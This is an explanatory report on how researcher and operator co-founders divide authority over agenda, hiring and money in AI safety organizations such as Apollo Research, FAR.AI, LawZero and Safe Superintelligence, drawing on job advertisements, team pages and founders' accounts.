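# Researcher and operator co-founder pairings in AI safety organizations

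## What is a researcher and operator pairing, and what work does it divide?

In a researcher and operator pairing, two people with different jobs run an organization together from its founding or soon after. The research lead sets the research direction and judges the quality of the research. The operator is responsible for finance, legal matters, hiring processes and administration, and often for fundraising. Some organizations in AI safety, the field of research that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, are led this way. Much of the field's work happens in small organizations, often nonprofits that are only a few years old and funded by grants.

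Outsiders know about these pairs mostly from team pages, job advertisements, announcements and forum posts. These sources show what an organization wanted or chose to tell, and much less about how two people shared the work in practice. Titles are also a poor guide. A research lead may be an executive director, a chief executive or a scientific director. An operator may be called a co-founder or a chief operating officer (COO), the executive who runs internal operations and is usually second in command. The nonprofit SaferAI's advertisement *Chief Operating Officer (COO)* assigned nearly everything except the research to that one post, including fundraising, management, hiring, strategy and organization-wide processes.

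The most important kinds of authority in a pairing are over the research agenda, hiring and money. Authority over the agenda covers which questions the organization works on, in what order, and how it decides to drop one. Authority over hiring covers who joins, on what terms, and who has to leave. Authority over money covers where the organization raises it, what it spends it on and how much it keeps in reserve. The three overlap. For example, hiring a specialist in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is also a bet on that line of research and adds a salary to pay every month.

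### The work of the first year

New research organizations face much the same jobs whatever they study. The most complete list of the operator's jobs is in *Founding Operations Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence Studies, which was then forming in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The remaining jobs come from founders' accounts. Some jobs require professional expertise, such as an accountant's or an immigration lawyer's, while others require research judgment, the ability to tell in advance which projects, results and researchers are promising. The right-hand column is inferred from the advertisements and accounts, and a small team may well divide the jobs differently.

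| Task | Authority it touches | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity or fiscal sponsor | Money | Professional expertise |
| Bank account and payroll | Money | Professional expertise |
| Grant applications and reports | Money, agenda | Both |
| Contracts | Money | Professional expertise |
| Visas | Hiring | Professional expertise |
| Office | Money | Professional expertise |
| Computing | Money, agenda | Both |
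| Recruitment of researchers | Hiring, agenda | Both |
| Project selection | Agenda | Research judgment |
| Supervision | Agenda, hiring | Both |
| Publication | Agenda | Research judgment |

The legal form comes first, because funders and employees need a legal entity to deal with. Founders can register their own nonprofit, which in the United States means incorporating, applying for tax exemption, filing annual returns and writing policies on governance and expenses. The alternative is a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives money and employs staff for a project that has no legal entity of its own. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a forum guide by an employee of the sponsor Rethink Priorities, describes the usual terms. The sponsor accepts the grants, hires the staff, sponsors their visas and typically handles payroll and tax filings. It charges a fee, often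 6 to 10 percent of the project's income, and keeps ultimate control of the project's assets. Because a lawsuit against one project can hurt all the others, the sponsor has reason to be cautious about how each project spends, hires and travels.

New projects accept these terms partly for speed and partly for access to money. The sponsor Ashgro notes in *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* that some grantmakers fund only public charities, and a sponsored project can use its host's charity status. Sponsorship can be temporary. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, announced its launch in 2023 as a project under Rethink Priorities. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.

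Banking, payroll and contracts follow. Amateur mistakes here can be expensive. Treating an employee as a contractor can lead to back pay and fines, and badly kept accounts can cost a nonprofit its tax exemption. Outside firms sell most of this work, and how much of a founder's week it takes depends largely on whether the founder uses them. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, the solo founder of Formation Research estimated that legal work took about 5 percent of working time, thanks to an incubator and to Impact Ops, a firm that helped with the fiscal sponsorship, grant administration and contracts. By contrast, the Future of Life Foundation's *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist* advertisement allotted half of a full-time post to setting up and running operations at one new advocacy organization.

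Visas and leases also require specialist work, which increases as the staff grows. Apollo Research's *Legal & Compliance Manager* advertisement combined immigration, office leases, commercial contracts and compliance in one job reporting to the COO. This was Apollo's first full-time legal post, roughly two and a half years after its founding. The institute in Cambridge had a tighter timetable and wanted its operations lead to find temporary space near the universities and arrange payroll, insurance and a first budget by September 1, 2026.

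Grant applications are harder to assign to one person. A funder wants a research plan, which the research lead has to write or at least believe in, and it also wants a budget and later an account of the spending. Grants matter because they extend the organization's runway, the number of months it can pay its costs from the money it holds. A group that has $900,000 and spends $150,000 a month has six months. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) said it had set itself a minimum of six months. By then it had raised philanthropic money from seven sources and won two commercial contracts, and its spending in the last two full quarters had stayed within 2 percent of budget. Its leaders also reported that fundraising had taken far more of their time than they expected, which took time away from the research. Some candidates went to industry because Apollo could not make firm offers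 quickly enough or match the salaries they expected.

In computing and recruitment, the two kinds of skill can depend closely on each other. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Andrew Draganov, a research lead, and Erin Robertson, a co-director of the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, described building an alignment team in London. The team first won a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute on a promise to hire researchers, then applied to another funder for computing. Before the team could apply for computing, someone had to estimate how much the experiments would need.

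When hiring, the team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the results anonymously. Draganov thought the proposals and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process. Running such a test involves organizing invitations, payments, deadlines and anonymized files, and the grader has to be able to recognize a good research proposal. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review by the advice organization 80,000 Hours, says full-time recruiters similarly need to know the organization's work well and have good taste in candidates.

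Of everything on the list, project selection belongs most clearly to the research lead. In its first year, Apollo set out to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive. The project turned out much larger than planned, and the group cut it down to a small part of the original question. Foreseeing this would have taken research expertise, and even the researchers missed it. Publication decisions require similar judgment. Apollo held back its interpretability results for six months because it feared they would help others build more capable systems. The loss of feedback did more harm than the group had expected, and a year in, its leaders were still unsure whether they had made the right choice.

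Supervision is less clear-cut. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), a research manager needs some familiarity with the research but often doesn't need to be a great researcher. The article, which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the research training programme MATS, describes former project managers and executive coaches as able to do the job well. That seems right for keeping people on schedule and out of trouble, but the manager will usually need a researcher's help to judge whether a surprising result is real.

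### Hard and soft operations

People who recruit for AI safety organizations distinguish "hard" operations (finance, law and human resources) from "soft" operations (programme management, talent management and the general work of getting projects done). In forum posts in 2026, some of them argued that an experienced professional can do hard operations well without any background in AI safety, while soft operations need someone who knows the field. They reasoned that a programme manager in a small organization makes strategic choices almost every week. For example, if a fellowship has thirty places and two hundred plausible applicants, whoever draws up the shortlist is deciding what kind of research the field will get more of.

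Others, several of them with careers in operations, think this is overstated. They argue that the manager of a training course can handle the schedule, staffing and budget without being an expert in the subject, and can hire an expert to write the content. Some managers add that a senior professional can pick up enough context in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to acquire. Both sides argue from experience, and neither compares how the two kinds of hire turned out. The distinction probably matters most in very small teams, where the same person may run payroll and select fellows.

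Job advertisements partly support the sceptics. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that leadership posts most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and that research and technical skills mattered little. But a founder who leads the research never applies for the post, so a count of advertisements will miss many of the leaders who have research skills.

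### Co-founder or early hire

An operator can join as a co-founder or as an early employee, and the daily work may be much the same, but the standing is different. The founder of Lens Academy, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI risk, wrote while looking for a co-founder that this was "not really a role you can hire for". The two would divide the work, including strategy, by strengths and interests, and would raise the money for their own salaries together. Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, instead advertised for an operations generalist as its third employee, at $80,000 to $130,000 plus benefits. That person would help build the organization, but in a role that others had defined.

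The role at the institute in Cambridge fell somewhere in between. It offered a salary equivalent to $160,000 to $230,000 and a possible path to executive director, but the research leadership set the scientific agenda. The founders also had to approve major budget commitments, legal decisions, key hires and public-facing materials, so a job with "founding" in its title can carry much less authority than that of a co-founder.

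A technology start-up usually gives a co-founder shares. A nonprofit has no shares to give, as Lens Academy told applicants, but a co-founder can have a seat on its board, which has legal authority over the organization and can appoint and remove its chief executive. The California Corporations Code (2005), in its rules for companies, places all corporate powers under the board's direction and lets the board delegate day-to-day management. An agreement between two founders about who decides what therefore holds only as long as the board accepts it.

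Two salaried founders cannot always both sit on that board. Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code, which governs certain nonprofits in the state, says that no more than 49 percent of the directors may be people the corporation has paid for services in the past twelve months, or their close relatives. A board of three therefore has room for one paid founder. If both founders want seats, they need at least three unpaid directors, because two out of four would be 50 percent. If only one founder takes a seat, only that founder can vote on the other's future.

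When a project has a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor and its board hold final legal control, but the project can still gather its own advisers. The founder of Formation Research asked a few people to act as unofficial trustees and meet quarterly, and some of them later became the legal board.

The difference in standing between a co-founder and an early hire matters most when one of them has to be removed. A chief executive can ordinarily dismiss an early hire, but a co-founder of equal rank answers to the board, which may be slow to act against either founder if the two chose it together.

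### Why share the top at all?

The usual argument is that few people can do both jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo, wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that people able both to build an organization and to steer a good research agenda "may just be fairly rare". Kidd goes further in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and suggests that the two sets of traits conflict, because the sceptical, risk-averse, theoretical mindset that leads people to worry about AI seldom leads them to launch companies and win over investors. Kidd offers this as a loosely supported opinion, and the same post names eight successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn. The list shows that researchers can found organizations, but not how many of them had an operator alongside.

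Leases and grant budgets take time away from a research lead's research, and a pairing lets each person do the work they are better at.

None of this proves that the operator has to be a co-founder. Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn feared that operations would be the bottleneck, but found that good operations people were keen to join and outside help was plentiful. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, reported in 2026 that the field lacked executives, especially people who had managed and grown a team of thirty or more. The two reports are compatible, because a new group can fairly easily hire or contract people to handle bookkeeping and visas but may struggle to find someone to share in running the organization. The case for a full pairing is strongest where help with running the organization is missing.

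The drawback is that two people now have to agree, and each has to judge work they cannot do themselves. The Rethink Priorities employee observes that founders without operations experience find it hard to evaluate candidates for operations roles. The same inexperience makes it hard to tell later whether the person they chose is good at the job. The operator has similar trouble judging research. Apollo spent about nine months trying to build a new interpretability framework, and because the parts could not easily be checked separately, even its researchers waited longer than they had expected to learn whether the whole was working. An operator deciding whether to keep funding such a project has to rely mostly on what the research lead says.

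## Which AI safety organizations have been run this way, and what became of the pairs?

At least eight AI safety organizations have at some point been led by a research lead and an operator. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, the table lists the founders' early roles, which are well known in the field but may have changed since. The other rows are based on the organizations' own pages and statements, with press reports filling some gaps.

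| Organization | Research lead | Operator | How the operator joined | Top title | State, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, at first with Lee Sharkey | Chris Akin | As COO, by August 2023 | Hobbhahn | Sharkey has left; Hobbhahn and Akin in post, November 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | Karl Berzins | Co-founder | Gleave | Both in post on the current team page (undated) |
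| LawZero | Yoshua Bengio | Sam Ramadori | 16 days after the launch | Shared | Both in post, July 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Daniel Gross | Co-founder | Gross, then Sutskever | Gross left in June 2025; Sutskever chief executive, July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Co-founder | Dario Amodei | Roles as of the founding, 2021 |
| MIRI | Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Malo Bourgon | Later, as an employee | Bourgon | All in post, 2026 |
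| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks | Oliver Zhang | Co-founder | Hendrycks | Roles as of the founding, 2022 |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris | Nate Thomas | Co-founder | Thomas, then Shlegeris | Early roles; scaled down by September 2023 |

This section omits METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, because it seems to have had one founder and no operator of similar standing. LawZero's *Team* page, which includes people from other institutions, lists METR's chief executive simply as "Founder & CEO".

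### Four forms

In the most common arrangement, a researcher is chief executive and the operator is second in command, often as president. FAR.AI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety are examples. A few organizations have instead made the operator chief executive while someone else led the research. Safe Superintelligence did this for its first year, and MIRI has a similar arrangement now. Its *Team* page lists Bourgon as chief executive, Soares as president and Yudkowsky as co-founder, with no executive title.

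LawZero has two heads of equal rank, one for science and one for everything else. Apollo began with two research founders, and a COO joined them within about three months.

An organization can change form without much notice. Apollo lost one of its research founders and now looks like other groups with a researcher in charge and an operator second. Safe Superintelligence lost its operator and put the researcher in the top job.

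The operator's job also changes as the staff grows. FAR.AI and MIRI each have a COO in addition to the two or three people at the top, and MIRI also has a chief financial officer. LawZero has a vice-president for development and operations under its executive director. The operator may well run payroll in a group of five, but in a group of fifty somebody else usually does that, and the operator's job is closer to general management.

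### Apollo Research

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on May 29, 2023, with an agenda split between interpretability and behavioural evaluations, which test whether a model will deceive people in practice. In a hiring post that August, the organization named three leaders. Hobbhahn, the chief executive, advised the evaluations team; Sharkey, the chief strategy officer, advised the interpretability team; and Akin was COO. Each half of the agenda therefore had a founder who could judge the research, with Akin as the operator for both.

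Akin was at Apollo Research almost from the beginning but did not have a founder's title. The exact start date is unclear. Apollo's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Akin among the "starting members", but Apollo edited the post after publishing it. The same list notes that another starting member, Beren Millidge, had left on good terms for a different opportunity. Akin was certainly in the job by August. An old version of Apollo's *Our Team* page lists Hobbhahn and Sharkey as co-founders and Akin only as COO.

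Akin's earlier career was outside AI. In *Chris Akin*, a profile for the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, Akin describes fifteen years of building operations and commercial teams, from launching consumer brands in East Africa to advising large corporations. The profile lists the COO's responsibilities as legal work, finance, hiring, commercial matters and corporate governance. Most of that is "hard" operations, and Akin's long stay fits the view that an experienced professional can do such work without a background in the field. But this is a single case, and the job description is Akin's own.

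When Apollo Research launched, its founders estimated that they were $1.4 million short for the first year and could make good use of another $7 million to $10 million. The following month Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs, slightly more than the shortfall (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Apollo then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. In its first-year review, Apollo attributed the smooth growth to processes it had put in place beforehand, and reported that new employees were typically ready to contribute to core projects within one or two weeks.

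This is about as close as the public record comes to showing what an operator contributed, and it is still indirect, because the review describes the organization's processes without crediting them to any one person. The leaders also admitted that they had been wrong to go nine months without official outside advisers, a mistake that had little to do with how they had divided the work. By April 2024 they had three advisers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined Apollo's board.

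Sharkey has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, and is a principal investigator there, according to MATS's profile *Lee Sharkey*. Sharkey's forum profile, also titled *Lee Sharkey*, links to a January 2025 paper on Apollo's publications site, so the departure from Apollo probably came after that month. Neither profile gives a reason for the move.

Apollo also seems to have dropped interpretability, Sharkey's half of the original agenda. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three lines of work: research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals), tools that monitor coding agents, and governance. It is unclear from public sources whether Sharkey left because Apollo was giving up interpretability, Apollo gave it up because Sharkey left, or the two events were largely unrelated.

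Hobbhahn's job also changed, though he and Akin have kept their titles for more than three years. In Apollo Research's undated advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Hobbhahn, the chief executive, still managed and advised the evaluations team, and Alexander Meinke was one of its members. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page, current in November 2026, lists Meinke as head of research and Hobbhahn under leadership and under monitoring and product. So part of Hobbhahn's work leading research has passed to an employee who rose through the team.

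Apollo Research's founders planned to leave their fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, after 6 to 12 months, but announced the move after almost 32 months. The change required much of the work that Akin's profile covers. Apollo Research raised money from investors, hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property, and bought that property from the nonprofit at the assessed price. It also created a separate team to build products.

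The new company has a board of three. One seat belongs to a "mission director", who must be independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Kokotajlo was the first mission director. Apollo did not name the other two directors in the announcement, so it is unclear whether Hobbhahn, Akin or both have a vote.

### FAR.AI

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does technical safety research and runs events and programmes for other researchers. In September 2023, Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* included it among the promising organizations of the previous two years. Its two co-founders still hold the two highest posts. Its current *Team* page lists Gleave as chief executive and Berzins as president.

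The page names about fifty staff, roughly half of them technical. Six people work in operations, including a head of finance, a finance manager and specialists in recruitment and personnel. Boston Nyer is COO, and there is also a chief growth officer. Berzins therefore has a full operations department to rely on. It is unclear from the title of president which parts of the work Berzins still handles personally. Berzins may oversee the whole department or may have moved on to other work, such as fundraising or partnerships.

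Both founders sit on the board, with three people for whom the page lists no other role. Five is the fewest seats that allow two paid founders under California's 49 percent limit on paid directors. Berzins, the operator, has the same vote as Gleave, and the three outside directors can outvote the two founders together. Few other operators in the table are in this position.

FAR.AI has published no account of how Gleave and Berzins met, what they agreed at the start or how they settle disagreements, perhaps because nothing has forced them to. Founders have to explain themselves when one leaves or the organization changes its legal form, but a pair that gets along for years may never write anything down. The absence of news is weak evidence that the pairing works, and it could equally mean that the two have kept their titles while their actual jobs diverged.

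### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had already won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, started work on LawZero in the spring of 2024. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, traces the project to Bengio's alarm at the abilities of ChatGPT the year before. The aim was to build "Scientist AI", a system that would give truthful answers and assess the risks of what other AI systems do, without pursuing goals of its own.

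LawZero grew inside Mila, a research institute Bengio had founded, and became a separate nonprofit on June 3, 2025. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) named Bengio president and scientific director and said it was still assembling a leadership team. It had more than 15 researchers. Bengio had raised $30 million, which LawZero expected to last about 18 months, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Mila stayed on as "operating partner", so LawZero did not have to build everything from scratch.

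Ramadori was appointed sixteen days later, on June 19 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab*). Ramadori had been chief executive of BrainBox AI, a Montreal company whose software makes buildings more energy-efficient, and before that a managing partner at two investment firms. Bengio and Ramadori became co-presidents, with Bengio also serving as scientific director and Ramadori as executive director. LawZero said this structure combined Bengio's scientific leadership with Ramadori's "operational and strategic expertise". Ramadori was to help expand the technical team, raise more money from donors and set up LawZero's governance.

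The two are formally equals, but some news coverage has presented Ramadori as the one in charge. Hemmadi's headline described Ramadori as coming to "lead" the lab, and a photo caption in Patriquin's article called Ramadori the chief executive. LawZero itself was still using the shared title on July 27, 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

In January 2026, LawZero (2026) named a six-member board chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. Bengio and Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, are also members, but Ramadori is not. So although the two presidents have the same rank in daily work, only Bengio has a vote on the board that supervises them both. LawZero called these its initial appointments, so this could change.

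By July 2026 the staff had grown to about 40. Ramadori expected to reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later, and was asking the Canadian government for money for growth and computing. Catherine Saine, who had moved from Mila late in 2025, was vice-president for development and operations, which left Ramadori free to concentrate on funding and expansion.

In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the organization would open an office in Berlin and secure dedicated computing in Canada through two data centre companies. At the spending rate Bengio had given at the launch, the first $30 million would have run out around December 2026, although LawZero had since found other donors.

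Ramadori was hired to raise money, and the organization raised a great deal, but the co-presidency may not be the reason. Bengio is the most cited computer scientist in the world, and Canada's AI minister had appeared with him at public events before the funding was agreed. A government might well have backed him with a less experienced partner, or with none. Ramadori more plausibly made the spending possible. Bengio would have had little time for research if he had also had to open an office abroad, contract for computing and hire sixty people in a year.

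### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the only one of these four organizations to have lost its operator. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. The founders said their sole focus was to build a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human (Fortune, 2024).

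Gross was the first chief executive, an unusual choice because Sutskever was by far the best-known researcher of the three and the company had only the promise of research to sell. Having Gross as chief executive freed Sutskever from the formal duties of running a company, and Gross brought connections to investors. In September 2024 SSI announced that it had raised $1 billion. One of the backers was NFDG, the investment partnership of Gross and Nat Friedman.

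The arrangement lasted about a year. On July 3, 2025, SSI's *Updates* (2025) page posted a message from Sutskever to staff and investors. He wrote that Gross's time at the company had been "winding down" and had ended on June 29. Sutskever was "now formally CEO" and Levy was president. *Sutskever becomes Safe Superintelligence CEO* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported the same titles. Gross went to Meta, which was then hiring leading AI researchers from its competitors, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

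In his message, Sutskever thanked Gross for "early contributions" and gave no reason for the departure. He also mentioned rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI, and said that SSI meant to carry on with its own work. He did not link the rumours to Gross's decision to leave.

Sutskever wrote in the message that the technical team "continues to report to me", which means that it had reported to Sutskever while Gross was chief executive. Gross's title had never carried authority over the research team, so nobody had to take over the science when Gross left. Somebody did have to take over whatever Gross had been doing about money, hiring and contracts, but Sutskever did not say who. Levy, the new president, is the obvious candidate by title, but Levy and Sutskever, the new chief executive, had both come from OpenAI, and neither had joined SSI as its businessperson.

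SSI had recently raised another $2 billion, so it did not urgently need a fundraiser, and it could offer a replacement shares in the company. A small nonprofit would have neither advantage, and one with six months of runway would be in much more trouble if it lost the person who wrote its budgets and dealt with its funders. But SSI's wealth probably also made it easier for Gross to leave, since people who help found billion-dollar AI companies have other offers.

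### Who is missing from the table

Every organization in the table lasted long enough to put up a team page, and most are well known, so they are not a random sample of the pairs people have tried. Hobbhahn recommended in 2023 that two to five people work together for about six months on independent funding, and disband with "no hard feelings" if it did not go well. A researcher and an operator who followed that advice and disbanded would probably have left no public trace. The table also leaves out the pairs that incubators put together.

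Funders select among teams even earlier. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, wrote that funding new organizations often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change. If funders also felt safer with teams that included an experienced operator, more pairs would have received the money to start, and pairs would be common among the surviving organizations even if they were no better at running them.

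Organizations also write more when things go well. In *Timaeus in 2024*, the research group Timaeus reported growing from four people with $145,000 to eight people with about $2.5 million in a little over a year. A group that had shrunk would have had less reason to publish a review and fewer people to write it.

Organizations also overwrite their team pages, so the table probably undercounts departures, especially early and quiet ones. Apollo's leadership listing in November 2026 shows one co-founder and a COO, with no sign of the second research founder who once had half of the agenda. FAR.AI's page could be missing a similar history.

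The pairings are also recent. LawZero's two presidents had worked together for thirteen months when it last confirmed their titles, in July 2026, barely longer than Gross stayed at SSI. Of the four pairs described here, only those at Apollo and FAR.AI have had time for several rounds of fundraising and hiring, and of those two, only Apollo's has a history that is public in any detail.

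## How are agenda, hiring and money divided in daily work?

The fullest descriptions of an operator's daily work are in job advertisements. Between 2024 and 2026, AI safety organizations advertised at least nine posts for a COO, a director of operations or a head of operations. All nine made the operator responsible for finance, and most also for running the hiring process, but none gave the operator control of the research agenda. They differed mainly in how much say the operator would have in matters close to the research.

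Job advertisements show which duties an organization's leaders intended for a role, but not how they later made decisions. SaferAI told applicants that it could adapt the COO's duties, or share them with the executive director, to suit the person it chose. METR's 2025 advertisement for a director of operations listed fundraising as an optional duty. Stephanie Palla now has that job, and METR's short profile, *Stephanie Palla*, mentions finance, people operations and business operations but not fundraising. Several organizations also promised that the operator would be a "thought partner" to the person in charge, which could mean influence over strategy or just regular conversations.

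These posts were also for employees, not co-founders.

### What the operator is hired to do

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, advertised for a COO who would report to the executive director. The listing, *Chief Operating Officer*, had a deadline of October 31, 2025. The COO would be the "owner" of fundraising, hiring and operations. In fundraising, the COO would manage relationships with funders, forecast the runway, advise on when to apply, and handle proposals, budgets and reports. In hiring, the COO would define each role with the executive director and then run the whole process, including finding candidates, interviews, work tests and reference checks. Operations included setting up systems, tracking goals, and supervising an operations associate and the outside accountants.

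SaferAI also involved the COO unusually closely in research. The COO would review major outputs, including technical papers, for clarity, rigour and fit with the organization's strategy, and would challenge the executive director's plans and the order of new projects. Yet SaferAI listed research judgment only as a "nice to have" and asked for two years of relevant experience. A COO without research judgment could assess a paper's clarity and strategic fit but would struggle to assess its rigour.

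Within six months, SaferAI's COO was supposed to secure more than $1 million in committed funding and cut the number of people reporting directly to the executive director from five to three. SaferAI also wanted the COO to be able to keep everything running at full performance while the director was away.

A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had advertised for a COO at $250,000 to $300,000, in a listing titled *Chief Operating Officer* with a deadline of October 9, 2024. The COO would oversee internal work on finance, compliance and legal matters, and external work on communications, partnerships and fundraising. With Dan Hendrycks, the director, the COO would also maintain a strategic plan and get funding and board approval for it. The duties included hiring and managing the project, operations and communications teams, but not reviewing research. A later version of the listing added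 staffing, programme management and oversight of "project lifecycles", which could have brought the COO closer to the research, depending on which projects the Center meant.

Four more job advertisements show how much the role varies. FAR.AI advertised for a *Chief Operating Officer (COO)* in August 2025, and METR and Timaeus each advertised for a *Director of Operations* the same year. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that studies the legal problems AI raises, was looking for a director of operations or COO in April 2026. In the table, "owned" means the operator would run the work, "shared" means the operator would advise, support or decide jointly with someone else, and "absent" means the advertisement lists no such duty.

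| Authority | SaferAI | Center for AI Safety, 2024 | FAR.AI | METR | Timaeus | LawAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Shared: advises on priorities, reviews papers | Shared: strategic plan | Absent | Shared: advises on strategy | Shared: contributes to planning | Shared: resolves trade-offs between teams |
| Hiring | Owned; role definitions shared | Owned | Owned | Owned | Shared: supports the process | Absent for researchers |
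| Money | Owned, including fundraising | Owned, including fundraising | Finance owned; fundraising shared | Finance owned; fundraising optional | Finance owned; fundraising shared | Finance owned; funder relations shared |

Marking most of the agenda row "shared" overstates the operator's role in choosing research. Nearly all the duties in that row concern the organization's overall strategy, such as whether to open an office or start a fellowship, and an operator can strongly influence those decisions without choosing any experiments.

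Advertisements for researchers are a better guide to who runs the agenda, because some describe a team that already exists. In Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*, Meinke coordinates the evaluations team's agenda with guidance from Hobbhahn, and team members lead individual projects. The advertisement does not mention a role in this for Akin, the COO. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026) sought someone to run one of several teams, which involved defining an agenda and building a team to pursue it. In both organizations, the chief executive has delegated some authority over the agenda to other researchers but not to the operator.

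An organization's size explains only part of the variation. FAR.AI, which had about 30 staff and expected to grow beyond 75, wanted a COO to manage the heads of three departments and told applicants they didn't need a background in AI or research. At SaferAI, which was smaller, the COO would do much more of the work personally and read the papers. Timaeus was also small, but its director of operations would only support hiring and fundraising. Timaeus offered $135,000, about half of what the Center for AI Safety was paying for a job that included both hiring and fundraising.

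FAR.AI's advertisement is the most useful for understanding a real pairing, because Berzins, a co-founder, was moving up from COO to president. The new COO would take over finance, personnel, business operations, legal work, compliance, risk and the co-working space, with an annual budget of more than $10 million. The COO would also work with Berzins and Gleave to find partnerships and funding. Berzins therefore probably gave up most of the internal work and kept some of the external work.

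### One research hire, step by step

No organization has published a full account of who is in charge when it hires a researcher, but METR, FAR.AI and Apollo have between them described most of the steps.

The two sides usually share the decision to open a post. In 2024, when METR had about 20 staff, it advertised for a head of operations to work under its COO (*Head of Operations*). The new hire would agree priorities with the COO, the chief executive and the head of research, and help turn them into plans for hiring, spending and technical needs. At SaferAI, the COO and the executive director would define each role together. The advertisements don't specify what happens if the research lead wants to hire and the operator thinks there is no money for it.

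Finding candidates is the operator's job. In METR's *Technical Recruiter* advertisement, also from 2024, the recruiter would report to the COO, seek out AI researchers and engineers, and keep a database of promising people. The recruiter would write the job description with the hiring manager, the executive director and the COO. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts AI safety researchers, advertised for a *Chief Operating Officer* to take charge of a recruiting process that would supply "excellent hires for managers".

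The operator's staff can also turn researchers away at the first screening. METR's recruiter would hold the first interviews and decide who went further, using criteria agreed with the hiring manager. *Operations Generalist* (FAR.AI, 2024) lists candidate screening among the duties of a junior operations post. Agreed criteria limit the damage a non-researcher can do, but someone still has to apply them to unusual candidates, such as a strong mathematician who has never published on machine learning.

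Responsibility for the work test is less clear. SaferAI gave it to the COO. At METR, the head of people would help grade tests, screen CVs and interview candidates, according to the job advertisement *Head of People*. METR advertised both that post, which reported to the chief executive, and a recruiter post, which reported to the COO, in 2024. The two advertisements don't make clear which leader METR meant to put in charge of hiring.

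Researchers have the largest part in the technical stages of hiring. Apollo's candidates have a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews on tasks like those in the job. The last interview is with Hobbhahn, the research lead, and Apollo's description of the process doesn't mention Akin.

FAR.AI asks much more of candidates for research lead. After a review of their past work and an hour-long call, they spend about three and a half hours interviewing and giving a talk to the research staff. They then do a five-day paid work trial, followed by reference calls and a final decision panel. The whole process takes about 50 hours. FAR.AI doesn't say who sits on the panel. At METR, the head of people would host the meetings to decide whom to hire, but would not necessarily have the deciding vote.

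The operator's side takes over again at the offer stage. METR's recruiter would prepare the offer, negotiate the pay and finalize the contract. FAR.AI's Head of People, who reports to the COO, is responsible for pay levels and the offer process. This gives the operator some power over who joins. FAR.AI advertised its research lead post at $170,000 to $270,000, with more for exceptional candidates, so someone has to judge which candidates are exceptional. If the research lead and the operator disagree, the candidate may take another job before they reach a decision.

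Dismissal is the least documented step. None of these organizations explicitly gave the operator the power to dismiss a researcher, though the operator's side typically handles the process around it. FAR.AI's head of people would run quarterly performance reviews, ensure that poor reviews came as no surprise, and advise the chief executive, president and COO on sensitive cases. At Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, the *People Operations Manager* would advise managers and employees when there were concerns about someone's performance. METR wanted its director of operations to help managers deal with such problems, and admitted to "a significant gap" in experience of managing people.

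The researcher's manager or the chief executive presumably makes the decision, and the manager may be neither the research lead nor the operator. FAR.AI also advertised for a *Head of Engineering (Research)* to improve how its research teams managed people and projects as they grew from 15 to 30 technical staff.

### How an operator shapes the agenda without controlling it

An operator's decisions can narrow a research lead's choices even when the lead has full authority over the agenda. The advertisements show where this could happen, but not how often it does.

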